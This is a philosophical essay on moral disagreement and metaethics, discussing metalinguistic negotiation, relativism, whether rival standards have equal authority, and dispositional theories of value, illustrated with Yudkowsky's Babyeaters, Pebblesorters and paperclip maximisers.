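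In Plunkett and Sundell's simplest example, Oscar and Callie have both tasted a pot of chili. Oscar says "That chili is spicy!" and Callie replies "No, it's not spicy at all." They agree about how it tastes, and there is no settled threshold for how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. Each says something true by their own threshold. But by using the word as they do, each also presses the other to adopt that threshold, and they can't both succeed. The outcome matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls the dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning that the speakers argue over how to use a word while using it.

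People can negotiate the meaning of words that seem more settled, too. Callers to a sports radio show argued whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They all knew how fast he had run. According to Plunkett and Sundell, they probably meant different things by "athlete" and were arguing over which meaning the word should have, given that people admire and reward whatever they call an athlete.

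The theory implies that both the Babyeaters and their opponents speak truly about the children, and that each side promotes its own use of "wrong". People tend to prevent what they call wrong and blame those who do it, so each side has a motive to make its own use prevail. The dispute would end if both sides adopted the same use.

Reasons can matter in such a dispute. If a biologist and a chef argue in a biology class about whether a tomato is a fruit, the biologist's meaning is better suited to the setting, because the things it covers belong together in nature. But the class has a purpose that both can recognise, and it is harder to name a purpose that would settle which meaning of "wrong" the human and the Babyeater should use.

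If the human and the Babyeaters agreed to speak of "wrong-human" and "wrong-Babyeater", their dispute over the word would end, but the Babyeaters would go on eating their children and the human would still object. This suggests that they weren't arguing about the word. Plunkett and Sundell reply by separating the topic of a dispute from the motive for having it. Martha and George have to decide which car to buy, so they argue about whether Subarus are good cars, but the topic of their argument is still the merits of Subarus. A dispute over "wrong" can likewise be about the word even if the speakers care about it because of the children.

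They also think people can disagree before anyone argues about a word. A moral concept's role includes guiding how people treat each other and what they hold each other responsible for. A utilitarian on Earth thinks one concept should have this role, and a Kantian on Moral Twin Earth thinks another should. These views conflict even if neither person has heard of the other. The subscripts don't remove that conflict, because the human and the Babyeater still have to decide which concept should guide conduct.

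The difficulty is that the meaning of "should" may also vary with the speaker. If it does, the human believes that her concept should-human do the job, and the Babyeater believes that its own concept should-Babyeater do it. Both may be right, so we still haven't identified a disagreement between them. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that their account is harder to apply to the most basic normative words, which we use to explain the others, though they deny that disagreement alone proves that everyone means the same thing by them. Gibbard offers one solution, which is to treat the "should" in these beliefs as part of a plan. But then the conflict between plans explains the disagreement, and negotiating over the word is only one way of expressing it.

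Marques goes further in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The human crew illustrate why the negotiations might not be necessary, since the crew would oppose the Babyeaters just as strongly if the translation program left out the moral words and reported only what the aliens intended to do.

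### No common language

Oscar and Callie share a kitchen, and the radio callers have a list to agree on, but humans and Babyeaters share no language or institution. Each side uses its own word, which the translation program replaces with the other side's, so they seem to have no single word to argue over.

In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast objects that Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification wrong when they say that speakers negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its prior social role. When two species have just met, no word has a prior role in their dealings with each other. Rast suggests instead that words have a core meaning, the lowest common denominator between speakers, which depends mainly on their need to coordinate. Humans and Babyeaters have no such need until they make contact, when they have to decide at least who may enter whose territory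 and what will count as an attack.

Suppose humans and Babyeaters draft a treaty allowing either side to intervene wherever the other commits an "atrocity". They would have to settle whether the word covers eating children, because that would decide whether a human fleet could lawfully rescue the children. Splitting the word into "atrocity-human" and "atrocity-Babyeater" wouldn't settle this, because they would still have to choose which kind the treaty allows them to prevent, and each choice would send the fleet to different places. So two species can have a dispute over a word, but only after they have used it for something that affects both of them.

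*Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* argues for another restriction, that speakers can convey a proposal about a word only if they know they are using it with different meanings. It also objects that Plunkett and Sundell must assume that competent speakers are unaware, on a massive scale, of what they are saying. Plunkett and Sundell consider this assumption harmless, because ordinary speakers can't be expected to notice whether they are arguing about a thing or about the best concept for it.

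If the restriction is correct, it limits the theory among humans, who usually assume they mean the same thing by "wrong". It causes less trouble on the starship, where the specialist has told the crew that the Babyeaters' word means something else. But someone who believes the specialist has less reason to press the Babyeaters about the word and more reason to talk about the children directly.

### Is the dispute only verbal?

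Some philosophers think that separating the meanings of a word leaves nothing important to argue about. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a LessWrong post, opens with the philosopher Peter Singer's complaint that disputes over the definition of morality are disputes over words and "raise no really significant issues". The post compares them to the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's brain. One could similarly argue that when the Babyeaters eat children, it is wrong in one sense and not in another, so there is nothing left to discuss.

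Will Sawin's *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, posted on LessWrong in 2011, objects that this approach sets aside the question people care about, which is what to do. Once we separate the two meanings of "sound", nobody has to choose between vibrations and experiences. But a captain who knows exactly what is wrong-human and what is wrong-Babyeater still has to decide whether to send a rescue party. If one officer advises her to send it and another advises against it, their advice still conflicts after they clarify what they mean by "wrong".

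That seems right as an objection to calling the dispute merely verbal, but it doesn't show that the captain's question has an answer that is true for everyone. Stevenson would say the officers disagree in attitude, and Gibbard would say they disagree in plan. Both can explain why the question remains open after the terms are defined, without adding a further moral fact. Yudkowsky would say the captain is asking what she should do, in the ordinary sense of "should", and that this question has an answer whether or not the Babyeaters care about it.

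The meaning given to a word can matter too. Plunkett and Sundell describe two people in a policy debate who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations' definition, which covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish people or get information from them. The other uses a definition the US Justice Department once held, under which the pain has to reach the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. They could agree that waterboarding is torture in one sense but not in the other, but it would be unwise to stop there, because the treatment of prisoners may depend on which definition is adopted.

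### A contest of wills?

If moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes, winning an argument seems to mean changing the other side's attitude by whatever method works. This worry is hard to dismiss because Stevenson defines a reason as any statement of fact that the speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. Suppose the human crew tell the Babyeaters that a warship will destroy their planet unless they stop. By Stevenson's definition, this threat appears to be a reason, just as a description of a child's fear is.

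Stevenson also accepted that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. Yale apparently denied him tenure over this conclusion, when people had the atrocities of the Second World War in mind. The philosopher Brand Blanshard thought general acceptance of such a theory would be "an international disaster".

Stevenson replied that believing in objective moral truths wouldn't stop dictators from reshaping moral codes to suit themselves. In his view, people who care about altruism have to argue for it, using clear reasons as well as the words "right" and "wrong", or they leave those words to their opponents. He also denied that people who disagree must be trying to win. They may be willing to change their own attitudes, and both sides may benefit from the exchange.

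These replies show that the theory need not lead to disaster, but they don't explain what is wrong with the threat. Expressivists, as Stevenson's successors are called, can explain it by treating the choice of method as a moral question. Stevenson distinguished how people do use language to change attitudes from how they ought to use it, and left the second question to ethics proper. An expressivist can therefore condemn threats and lies as strongly as anyone. In doing so, she expresses an attitude about how to treat people, and she may keep that attitude even when a threat would work and an honest argument would not.

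The expressivist's condemnation is in a sense just one more competing attitude, as a critic will say, but someone who would rather lose an argument than win it by a threat isn't simply trying to impose her will. Still, she can't point to a fact that the Babyeaters have missed. If both sides know everything relevant, argue honestly and still don't agree, she can say that the Babyeaters are wrong, and mean it, but on her theory this expresses her own opposition to what they do. A moral realist would add that one side has made a mistake, but this might not persuade anyone, since the Babyeaters could deny that the mistake was theirs.

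### What remains when the words are understood

The clash between the human and the Babyeater remains after each side understands the other's words, so if it is a disagreement, it is a substantive one. Plunkett and Sundell suggest a minimum requirement for disagreement, modeled on Gibbard's work. Two people disagree only if each accepts something whose demands are rationally incompatible with the demands of what the other accepts. What each accepts could be a belief, but also a plan or a desire. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee disagreement, and the two shoppers may meet it too.

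Disagreement in plan best deserves the name "disagreement." The parties answer the same question, what to do in a certain position, and no one can follow both answers. It also distinguishes disagreeing with the Babyeaters from merely wanting to stop them. A conflict of plans would make sense of Khoo and Knobe's finding that people often say a human and an alien disagree while doubting that one of them must be wrong. A dispute over a word can also be substantive, as in the treaty, but only because something else depends on the word.

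Requiring at least one party to a real disagreement to believe something false would rule out plans and every other candidate here. It would also rule out some ordinary disagreements. For example, John and his mother both know how dangerous football is and still disagree about whether he should play. A moral realist can reply that one of them has a false belief about what John should do, so the example can't refute realism. But people can recognise the disagreement without first deciding whether realism is true.

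Whether the war over the galaxy involves a disagreement depends on what humans would plan to do in a Pebblesorter's position. If someone would sort pebbles there, and fight for the room to do it, their conflict with the Pebblesorters is only over territory, and a fair division of the galaxy would end it. But someone who thinks that even a Pebblesorter should leave inhabited planets alone would still disagree with the Pebblesorters after both sides had agreed to the division.

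## Whether separate standards have equal authority

Dividing the galaxy fairly between the two species is appealing partly because it treats their standards as equals. The subscript notation alone makes that equality somewhat more appealing. "Should-human" and "should-Pebblesorter" look like two versions of one concept, and if neither version is the correct one, it seems arrogant to insist on ours.

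### What each notation suggests

In a LessWrong discussion in 2009, several readers wanted to use "should" for whatever an alien's own standard recommends. Yudkowsky warned that people keep the word's usual associations even when they think they are using a different definition. He thought that people who apply it to aliens and AIs will misjudge how these work. For example, someone who hears that a paperclip maximiser "should" make paperclips may expect it to feel guilty when it fails. He thought these people may also come to feel differently about their own morality.

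Another participant compared this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's attitude to "qualia", a word for the felt qualities of experience. On this reading of Dennett, the word is so closely associated with ideas such as privacy and indescribability that we shouldn't use it for anything that lacks them. Doing so would be like calling DNA "élan vital", the life force some biologists once believed in.

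Yudkowsky also drew an analogy with a proposal that "truth" has different values in different places, so we should write "true-A" and "true-B". If a religious community calls a statement true when its scripture contains it, Yudkowsky would say "recorded in the scripture" and leave out the word "true", because "true-B" would suggest that being recorded in a scripture is a local variety of truth. Similarly, he says that the aliens do what is "babyeating", which is not a local variety of what one should do.

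The analogy works only if the community uses its word to mean "recorded in the scripture." Believers who call their scripture true usually mean that it describes the world correctly, and this translation would turn their belief into a truism. The Babyeaters' dictionary entry has the same defect.

It is also unclear where the use of unrelated words should stop. One reader pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, a maximiser doesn't "care" about paperclips but "flarbs" about them, and caring would be as alien to it as flarbing is to us. But if we also gave up "want" and "goal", we could no longer explain why the machine is dangerous. Another reader felt that unrelated words leave out how people reach their moral views. She compared herself and Yudkowsky to travellers who reach different parts of one city by bicycle and by airship, while the Babyeaters reach another city by kayak. Sorting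 the travellers by destination groups the two humans together, while sorting them by vehicle separates all three.

| Notation | What the human and the Babyeater say | What it makes visible | What it suggests or hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared word | "It is wrong"; "It is not wrong" | The two are in conflict | Suggests that they are answering a common question, even if nobody has shown this |
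| Subscripts | "It is wrong-human"; "It is not wrong-Babyeater" | They apply different standards | Suggests two variants of one thing, with equal standing |
| Unrelated words | "It is wrong"; "It is babyeating" | The standards may have different subjects | Hides the conflict, and hides that both words guide their users' lives |

Yudkowsky's "p-right" falls between the last two rows, because it is a separate word that looks like a subscript. This may be one reason so many readers took him for a relativist.

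He may exaggerate how firmly the associations stick. Readers in 2009 mentioned everyday uses of "should" that depend on local custom, such as "You should not put your elbows on the table". One thought that "The Pebblesorters should avoid making piles of 1,001 stones" makes perfect sense. It does, because 1,001 is not prime (it is 7 × 11 × 13), and nobody who understands the sentence feels any pressure to avoid such heaps. But these examples are about manners or the means to an end. "The Babyeaters should eat their children" is harder to hear as mere advice, so his warning has more force for moral claims.

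When Yudkowsky said that people with a different concept should use a different word, a reader asked whether he meant that doing so would be right and good, or only that it would communicate better. The claim about communication is easier to defend, and it allows the notation to vary with the purpose. Someone predicting what a maximiser will do has little use for moral words, while a crew member comparing two codes may find it convenient to add subscripts to them. The choice of notation does not change how much authority a standard has.

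### Unranked standards have not tied

Without help from the notation, the inference to equal authority goes like this:

1. Each standard yields true claims in its own vocabulary.
2. No neutral standard ranks the standards.
3. So the standards have equal authority.

The opening premise is true but contributes almost nothing. Any rule yields true claims in its own vocabulary, even a rule to always choose the option that comes first alphabetically. We could call such options "a-right" and list them accurately, and still have no reason to choose one.

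Philosophers often contrast the rules of chess with the reasons against driving drunk. The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but you can ignore them if you aren't playing or have stopped caring about the game. The reasons against driving drunk seem to apply whether or not you have agreed to anything. Authority is whatever those reasons have and the rules of chess lack. It is hard to define authority without either making the definition so weak that the rules of chess meet it too or assuming in advance which standard has authority.

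Many realists think a neutral standard exists. But even if none does, it doesn't follow that separate standards have equal authority in the sense people usually intend. If nothing ranks two standards, then nothing ranks them as equal, just as two runners who have never raced each other haven't tied.

Two standards can be equal in authority only if some common scale ranks them, and this matters in practice. A judge who finds two claims to a field equally good has grounds for dividing it. If no law applies to the field, she has no legal grounds for dividing it or for giving it to either side. A small advantage is also enough to break a tie. Yet if the Babyeaters removed a minor inconsistency from their code, it would be strange to conclude that their standard now outranked ours. And if no improvement could ever put one standard ahead, there was no scale on which they could have tied.

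The thesis of equal authority could be true because the standards rank equally on some measure of their authority to direct what anyone does, or because no such measure exists. Only an equal ranking would be a reason to treat the standards alike. If no measure exists, the thesis gives the human crew no reason to compromise, doubt themselves or leave the Babyeaters alone.

Bernard Williams identified a similar confusion in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay about why we give special weight to human beings. People used to think that humans mattered enormously to the universe, and some who gave up this belief came to feel that human life is absurd because we matter so little to it. Williams replied that they had confused failing a test of cosmic importance with recognising that there is no such test. He suspected that Bertrand Russell made this mistake in writing about the tiny Earth and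 the pitiless expanses of space.

The universe doesn't favour our moral standard over that of agents with different values, but it doesn't follow that ours is no better. The lack of favour would count against our standard only if the universe were the kind of thing that could favour one.

Each standard normally comes first when judged by its own criteria. By the human standard, parents should spare their children and shouldn't act on the Babyeater standard, and by the Babyeater standard they should do the reverse. The maximiser could rank standards only by how many paperclips their holders would produce. It would normally put its own first, though it might rank another higher if someone offered to fill the galaxy with paperclips in return for its changing goals. None of these standards implies that all of them are equal. Someone could hold a standard that does, but it would be only one more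 standard, and its holder would disagree with the Babyeaters about whether to respect everyone else's.

The claim that the two standards have equal authority is false by both the human standard and the Babyeater standard. It could be true only by a neutral standard, and the argument for equal authority rests on the premise that there is none.

### Tolerance needs a moral premise

In 2009, one of Yudkowsky's critics thought that treating "should" as relative to a culture helps us to understand foreign customs, and that Yudkowsky's usage instead leads us to label other peoples as bad heathens. A custom is easier to understand if we know what its followers mean by their words, but knowing this doesn't settle whether to condemn the custom or interfere with it.

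In *Morality* (1972), Williams attacked what he regarded as the vulgar form of relativism, which treats these questions as one. Its defenders say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. Williams pointed out that this conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that the premise rules out, because it is about how all societies should treat one another and not just about what is wrong for a particular society.

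A relativist can repair the argument by saying only that interference is wrong by our standard. That is consistent, but it depends on what our standard requires. The claim that it forbids interfering even to save children from being eaten is a substantive moral claim, and most of the human crew would reject it. A Babyeater applying the same theory of language would reach a different result. The Babyeaters' standard apparently requires them to urge other species to eat their young, so a Babyeater who became a relativist would have no reason to stop.

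There are good moral arguments for tolerance. People who interfere abroad often misunderstand what they see, and wars fought to improve a foreign society can kill more people than the custom they were meant to end. But these arguments rest on facts about error and harm, so a realist can use them as easily as a relativist. They also have limits. Williams recalled that Cortés's soldiers, who were not moralists, were horrified when they found the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. He thought it absurd to dismiss this reaction as provincial, because it showed that the soldiers regarded the victims as people, even though their own conduct often failed to show this.

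### The benevolent aliens

*The Human Prejudice* gives reasons to doubt that a neutral standard, if we had one, would protect the weaker party. Williams imagines that aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

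Humans would probably divide into collaborators and resisters. Suppose the collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could accept, including the aliens. Williams notes that such principles may not settle how two very different species should live together, and that the best course may be to keep apart. If the species do have to share a life, the principles may not even require toleration of human peculiarities, because the aliens know from long experience that tolerating them causes injustice. The aliens might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that they would conclude this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he doesn't see how collaborators who were reluctant to agree could be sure that their reluctance wasn't one more prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which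 side are you on?"

The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, not to a claim that humans matter more to the universe. Williams considers this loyalty an ethical idea that we already use. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are. He denies that this loyalty is like racism. Once racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the abilities of the people they mistreated, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

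A critic can agree that loyalty needs no support from a cosmic standard and still ask how much it should count. Leaders also ask "Which side are you on?" before ordering their followers to do something shameful. Williams accepts that people may argue about the value of such loyalties, and that movements based on them often bring lies and violence.

Loyalty to humans also seems the wrong reason to rescue the Babyeaters' children, who aren't human. Williams's view allows a better reason, which is sympathy for other creatures. He regards this sympathy as part of a human outlook, as the word "humane" suggests, so we don't need to leave that outlook to care about them. But he adds that communicating with aliens would change our position. With animals, the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't offer or understand justifications. The Babyeaters can do both, so the crew also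 owe them a justification for whatever they decide to do.

Williams therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that we can act on our values without outside justification, but they differ on what reason to give when asked. Yudkowsky would say that a child will live, without mentioning humans, while Williams thinks we are often entitled to mention them.

### Asking which "ought" to follow

The worry remains that our standard is just the one we happen to have. Eklund raises it most sharply by imagining a community whose "ought" guides action as ours does but is true of different acts. If we write their word as "ought*", a visitor who knows both what she ought to do and what she ought* to do may still wonder which to follow. The same question arises on Moral Twin Earth.

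Her question is surprisingly hard to state. If she asks which word she ought to follow, the answer is trivially "ought", and if she asks which she ought* to follow, it is just as trivially the community's "ought*". She could ask which is really correct or which matters more, but the community may have its own "correct*" and "matters*", and these may favour "ought*". Inventing a neutral word doesn't help either, because if it guides action it becomes a third competitor, and if it doesn't, learning what it applies to won't tell her what to do.

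In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund uses this difficulty to examine what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours certain ways of acting and valuing. Objective truths about what we ought to do don't satisfy an ardent realist, because there are equally objective truths about what we ought* to do. She wants reality to favour "ought" over "ought*", but she seems unable to say so without using one of the disputed words. She can conclude that there is a further question nobody can express, or she can side with realists who think that any word with the role of "ought" must refer to the same thing, and so deny that such a community is possible.

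*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* makes a similar point against the philosopher Timothy Williamson. It grants him that realism about goodness is about as easy to establish as realism about other high-level properties, but argues that realists also wanted something like the properties Gibbard describes, which we treat in our reasoning as if they included a "conclusive to-be-doneness". A list of true statements containing "good" doesn't supply that, since another community could compile a similar list using its own word.

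Yudkowsky would say that the visitor's question only seems meaningful. When Allan asked which morality we should choose, Yudkowsky answered that "should" already refers to a standard. Even if the question were meaningless, it would plausibly seem meaningful because we are used to judging one standard by another, as when we ask whether to follow a rule of etiquette that would humiliate a guest. We then try to do the same with the standard we use to judge all the others, but we have nothing left to judge it by.

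That explanation may be correct, but it doesn't solve the visitor's problem. She understands etiquette and the meaning of "ought", but she has two complete guides to conduct that recommend different acts, and she has to do something.

### Reasons and shmeasons

The problem affects "reason" as well as "ought", and defenders of a standard usually appeal to reasons. David Enoch and McPherson have each used this problem against quietists, who hold that there are objective moral truths that need no backing from outside moral thought. The objection grants quietists most of what they claim. Suppose it is objectively true that a child's survival is a reason to press a button. We can define "shmeasons" that favour different acts, and it will be just as objectively true that a prime heap is a shmeason to move a pebble. If the quietist says that we have reason to follow reasons, her opponent can reply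 that we have shmeason to follow shmeasons.

If Yudkowsky says that only what is right gives us reasons to act, a Pebblesorter can likewise reply that only what is p-right gives p-reasons.

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has used the same strategy against a view about science. Call something "grue" if it is green until 2100 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2100 and green afterwards. Many philosophers prefer to describe the world in terms of green and blue, because these are closer to Lewis's real divisions, or natural properties. As Sider (2022) explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Dasgupta replies that properties are plentiful. Grue and bleen belong to a rival family, the "shmatural" properties, and describing the world in terms of that family has its own "shmvalue". He challenges realists to say why value matters and shmvalue doesn't. Sider thinks they can do so once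 they understand objectivity properly, so a matching set of concepts need not undermine facts stated in the original set.

The parallel gives some support to both sides. Hardly anyone gives up chemistry after learning about grue, which suggests that a rival vocabulary is not by itself a reason to doubt our own. But we can hope that "green" matches a real division in the world, and it is less clear what "right" would match.

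Finding a place for normative facts in the world doesn't obviously help. Dasgupta's *From Plotinus to Rorty* lists several attempts: utilitarians identify normative truths with truths about what maximises total happiness, divine-command theorists with truths about the will of a divine intellect, and expressivists trace normativity to our attitudes. Whichever we choose, an opponent can appeal to other, perfectly good facts about the same world. The Pebblesorters, for instance, can identify p-normative truths with truths about which acts maximise the number of prime heaps.

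Dasgupta holds that there are no right or wrong answers to practical questions about what to do, who to be or what to value, and that all ways of living are on a par. On this view, we have to decide whether to follow reasons or shmeasons, since neither choice is the correct one.

"On a par" can be read in the same two ways as "equal". If it means that the two ways of living tie, we can ask which standard they tie by. If it means only that no fact makes either choice correct, it doesn't follow that we should be indifferent between them. The lack of a correct answer wouldn't make it appropriate to toss a coin to choose between saving the child and building the heap, which would be terrible by any ordinary standard.

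A person moved by the child's fear is already responding to a reason, so she does not have to decide from a neutral standpoint. A Pebblesorter moved by the number 19 is likewise responding to a shmeason, and neither has skipped a step that the other took. Some philosophers therefore separate the question of what we ought to do, which has a true answer, from the question of what to do, which we answer by deciding. This distinction fits Gibbard's account of plans, and it explains how the visitor's question can stay open after she has learned all the facts. But it also means that nothing can make her decision correct, however sure of it she feels, and ardent realists find that unacceptable.

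### Telling someone to stop

Carlsmith asks whether people who accept that consequence can keep what he calls moral authority. He uses "subjectivism" broadly, for views on which what you should do ultimately depends on what you care about, or would care about after ideal reflection. Suppose you and a paperclip maximiser reach an empty planet. You want to build a utopia there, it wants to build paperclips, and neither of you will share or trade, so you fight. On a subjectivist view, the fight is impartially no different from one between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser.

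Carlsmith then describes a group of bored men who beat up a homeless man in an alley for fun. He imagines that if he came across them, he would want to tell them to stop, and would feel that he was speaking for something that binds them whether or not they listen. He wouldn't merely be telling them what he wants, or that they would regret the beating if they understood themselves better. Nor would he feel that he was imposing his will on them, the way they were imposing theirs on the victim.

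He explains the difference using Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall has developed. If you are standing on my foot, I can counsel you to move by telling you that the world would be better by your own standards if you did. I can also command you to get off, and I have the standing to demand it. Being right doesn't always give me that standing. I may know that Bob is making a serious mistake by refusing chemotherapy and still have no authority to order him into treatment.

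So objective values would not by themselves supply the authority that subjectivism seems to lack. If the universe favoured the utilitarian standard of maximising pleasure, you could correctly tell the men in the alley that they were failing to meet it, but you would still be giving them advice, even if it was better informed. Carlsmith concludes that subjectivism may be missing something other than objective values, which a subjectivist might also be able to supply.

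If Carlsmith is right, any entitlement to direct the Babyeaters has to come from something other than the objective truth of our standard, whether or not our standard is objectively true. This weakens the worry about equal authority, because people often assume that an objectively true standard would give us that entitlement and that without one we are merely stronger or weaker than the Babyeaters.

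Carlsmith tentatively suggests that it comes partly from norms that agents with very different values all have reason to adopt, because the norms let them pursue their ends without ruinous conflict. Someone who tells the men to stop is holding them to such norms and treating them as members of a community that lives by them, whereas nobody reasons with a tiger or an avalanche. This would let a subjectivist say that she speaks for more than her own preferences. Carlsmith is unsure how much the idea can explain.

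An appeal to shared norms has some force with the Babyeaters, who keep agreements and punish cheats. But if the content of those norms depends on what agents would accept to avoid conflict, the norms may not protect the children, who can only protest and run and so pose little threat to the adults. Carlsmith suggests that agents might choose the norms from behind something like a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Agents who might turn out to be children would not lightly agree to let parents eat their young. But the Babyeaters may see no reason to choose their norms that way, and the maximiser has even less reason to. It would keep to a shared norm for as long as conflict would leave it with fewer paperclips. Once it was strong enough to take the planet without a fight, we could tell it to stop, but we could no longer appeal to anything it had reason to accept.

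## Claims mistaken by the agent's own standard

Telling someone that they have failed by their own standard requires no authority over them. If the Babyeaters' standard forbids what they do, the human crew can point this out without appealing to a neutral standard. Whether the crew can ever do this depends on how wrong agents can be about what their own standard requires.

### Heaps of 91 and 1,957

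The Pebblesorters make the easiest mistakes to check. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, the Great Leader Biko makes a heap of 91 pebbles and proclaims it correct, and his followers make many more heaps of 91. Over the next few centuries, the best-educated Pebblesorters come to feel that 91 is incorrect, and eventually they scatter all these heaps, including Biko's original. They are right by their own standard, because 91 is 7 × 13 and therefore not prime.

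A later mistake did more harm, when two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. The war ended after a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 pebbles beside a heap of 103. This was persuasive because 19 × 103 = 1,957, though the fable leaves readers to work that out. The Pebblesorters judge by intuition and have no procedure like dividing by each prime in turn, which finds a factor of 91 on the fourth attempt and a factor of 1,957 on the eighth.

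Outsiders can sometimes know a standard better than the people who live by it. A human could have worked out the answer with a pencil and told both countries, without caring about heaps herself. One commenter on the fable noted that a superintelligent machine would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they had never noticed it themselves.

The Heap Relativists take changing opinions about heaps as proof that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. But people who apply a definite rule by intuition would also change their minds, especially about large numbers. The verdicts that survive in the fable all fit one rule, and random drift would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

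It is less obvious why 91 was a mistake and not an exception. Suppose Biko's followers had seen the 91 pebbles laid out in seven rows of thirteen, agreed that a layout like this would make any other heap incorrect, and still insisted that 91 was correct. We might then conclude that their standard was "prime, or 91". Nobody has written the standard down, so our only evidence for it is how they judge. We can call one judgement mistaken only if their other judgements, and what they would say after learning more, count against it. The Pebblesorters gave up 91 themselves, which is good evidence that it never met their standard.

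### False beliefs and plans that backfire

A person can also apply the right standard but get the facts wrong. A Pebblesorter who miscounts 24 pebbles as 23 will approve of a bad heap without any false belief about the number 24. The slaveholders in Harman's first society made a more serious mistake of this kind when they believed that slaves were subhuman.

The Babyeaters know that their children suffer, but they may be wrong about other facts. In their message to the humans, they claim that heavier selection among offspring speeds up evolution. If parents picked their victims at random, the culling would not select for any trait, and a Babyeater who ate children to speed up evolution would be making a mistake that a human biologist could correct.

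The Pebblesorters can also be mistaken about means. They are trying to create artificial intelligence by throwing algorithms together until a mind emerges, because they trust any clever mind to build correct heaps. Their evidence is that more intelligent creatures have always built better heaps. Fish build none, and the Pebblesorters' closest relatives, the Pebpanzees, manage heaps of 2 and 3 but occasionally make one of 9. The Pebblesorters believe that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have rewritten its goal once it became clever enough. But such a machine would have no more reason to change its goal than a paperclip maximiser would. The project is therefore reckless by the Pebblesorters' own standard, and the Heap Relativists are right to warn them about it, even though their view of heaps is mistaken.

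Even a paperclip maximiser can make these mistakes, for instance by building its factory on a flood plain. But correcting them doesn't change the agent's ultimate goal. If the Babyeaters have the facts right and choose effective means, a critic judging them by their own standard has to find a mistake about what they value.

### What an agent would value under better conditions

People make mistakes about what they value. Someone may work for years to become a judge, succeed, and discover that she only wanted her father's approval. We can measure such mistakes against an agent's idealised values, which are the values it would have if it were fully informed and had reflected coherently. Philosophers disagree about what the ideal conditions are and whether everyone would end up with the same values under them.

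*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium, discusses theories on which value depends on what people would favour under suitable conditions. David Lewis's contribution, reprinted under the same title (Lewis 1999), starts from the simple formula that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. But we can still be wrong about what is valuable, because we can be wrong about how we would respond under conditions we have never been in.

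For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desperately wants a drug but wishes he didn't want it does not value it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can. Someone who wants to know whether they value a life of solitary study would think through what its days would be like, including the lonely ones.

The formula also leaves open who "we" are. Lewis hoped for agreement, but his theory does not guarantee it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis calling his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" and explains that, on this view, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. A Babyeater's "we" may therefore refer to a different group from a human's, so both could be right about value. Lewis denied that his theory makes different things valuable whenever our dispositions change,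 but he admitted that it comes "too close for comfort" to doing so.

Davidson was more confident about agreement, arguing that people who were right about all the non-evaluative facts and fully understood one another would share their basic values. He appealed to the principle of charity, on which we can make sense of someone's desires only by assuming that many of them resemble ours. Lillehammer says in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that Lewis found such a view interesting but "too good to be true".

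Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of interpretation for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement it guarantees. For him, the agreement that matters is about what should happen to a particular person, and it doesn't require shared preferences. Harry prefers ice cream and Andy prefers pickled eels, but they can still agree about what each of them should have. Lillehammer argues that interpretation guarantees such agreement only for fairly basic values, without which we couldn't understand someone as acting for reasons. Davidson placed fairness, justice and social welfare far from these basic values. The human crew can understand the Babyeaters because both species are broadly consistent, pursue their aims and care about loyalty, but it doesn't follow that they would agree about what should happen to the children.

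### Smith's demand for convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith tries to reconcile three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, they are necessarily connected with motivation, and motivation requires desires. The difficulty is that a belief about what is right doesn't seem to guarantee a desire. Smith answers that the belief is about what we have reason to do, which is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Someone who believes that she would want this, yet doesn't want it, is failing by her own standard. Smith's view allows for people who are too exhausted or depressed to care about what they judge worth doing, because it requires only that they be either motivated or irrational.

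According to Smith, a fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, for example by adopting a general concern that makes sense of several particular ones. The fully rational self advises the actual self rather than simply setting an example. Smith's example is a squash player who has lost badly and is so angry that he might hit his opponent. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands, but his calm self would advise his angry self to stay away.

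Unlike Lewis, Smith thinks that claims about reasons presuppose that fully rational agents would converge in what they want. If I say that there is a reason to keep a promise, I am claiming that any fully rational agent would want someone in my circumstances to keep it. Smith hopes that argument will lead people to agree, and he points to moral disputes that it has already helped to settle. But if fully rational agents would not converge, his analysis implies that there are no normative reasons of the kind people claim to have. The 1989 symposium had already allowed for the possibility that a dispositional theory correctly describes our moral concepts but nothing satisfies them.

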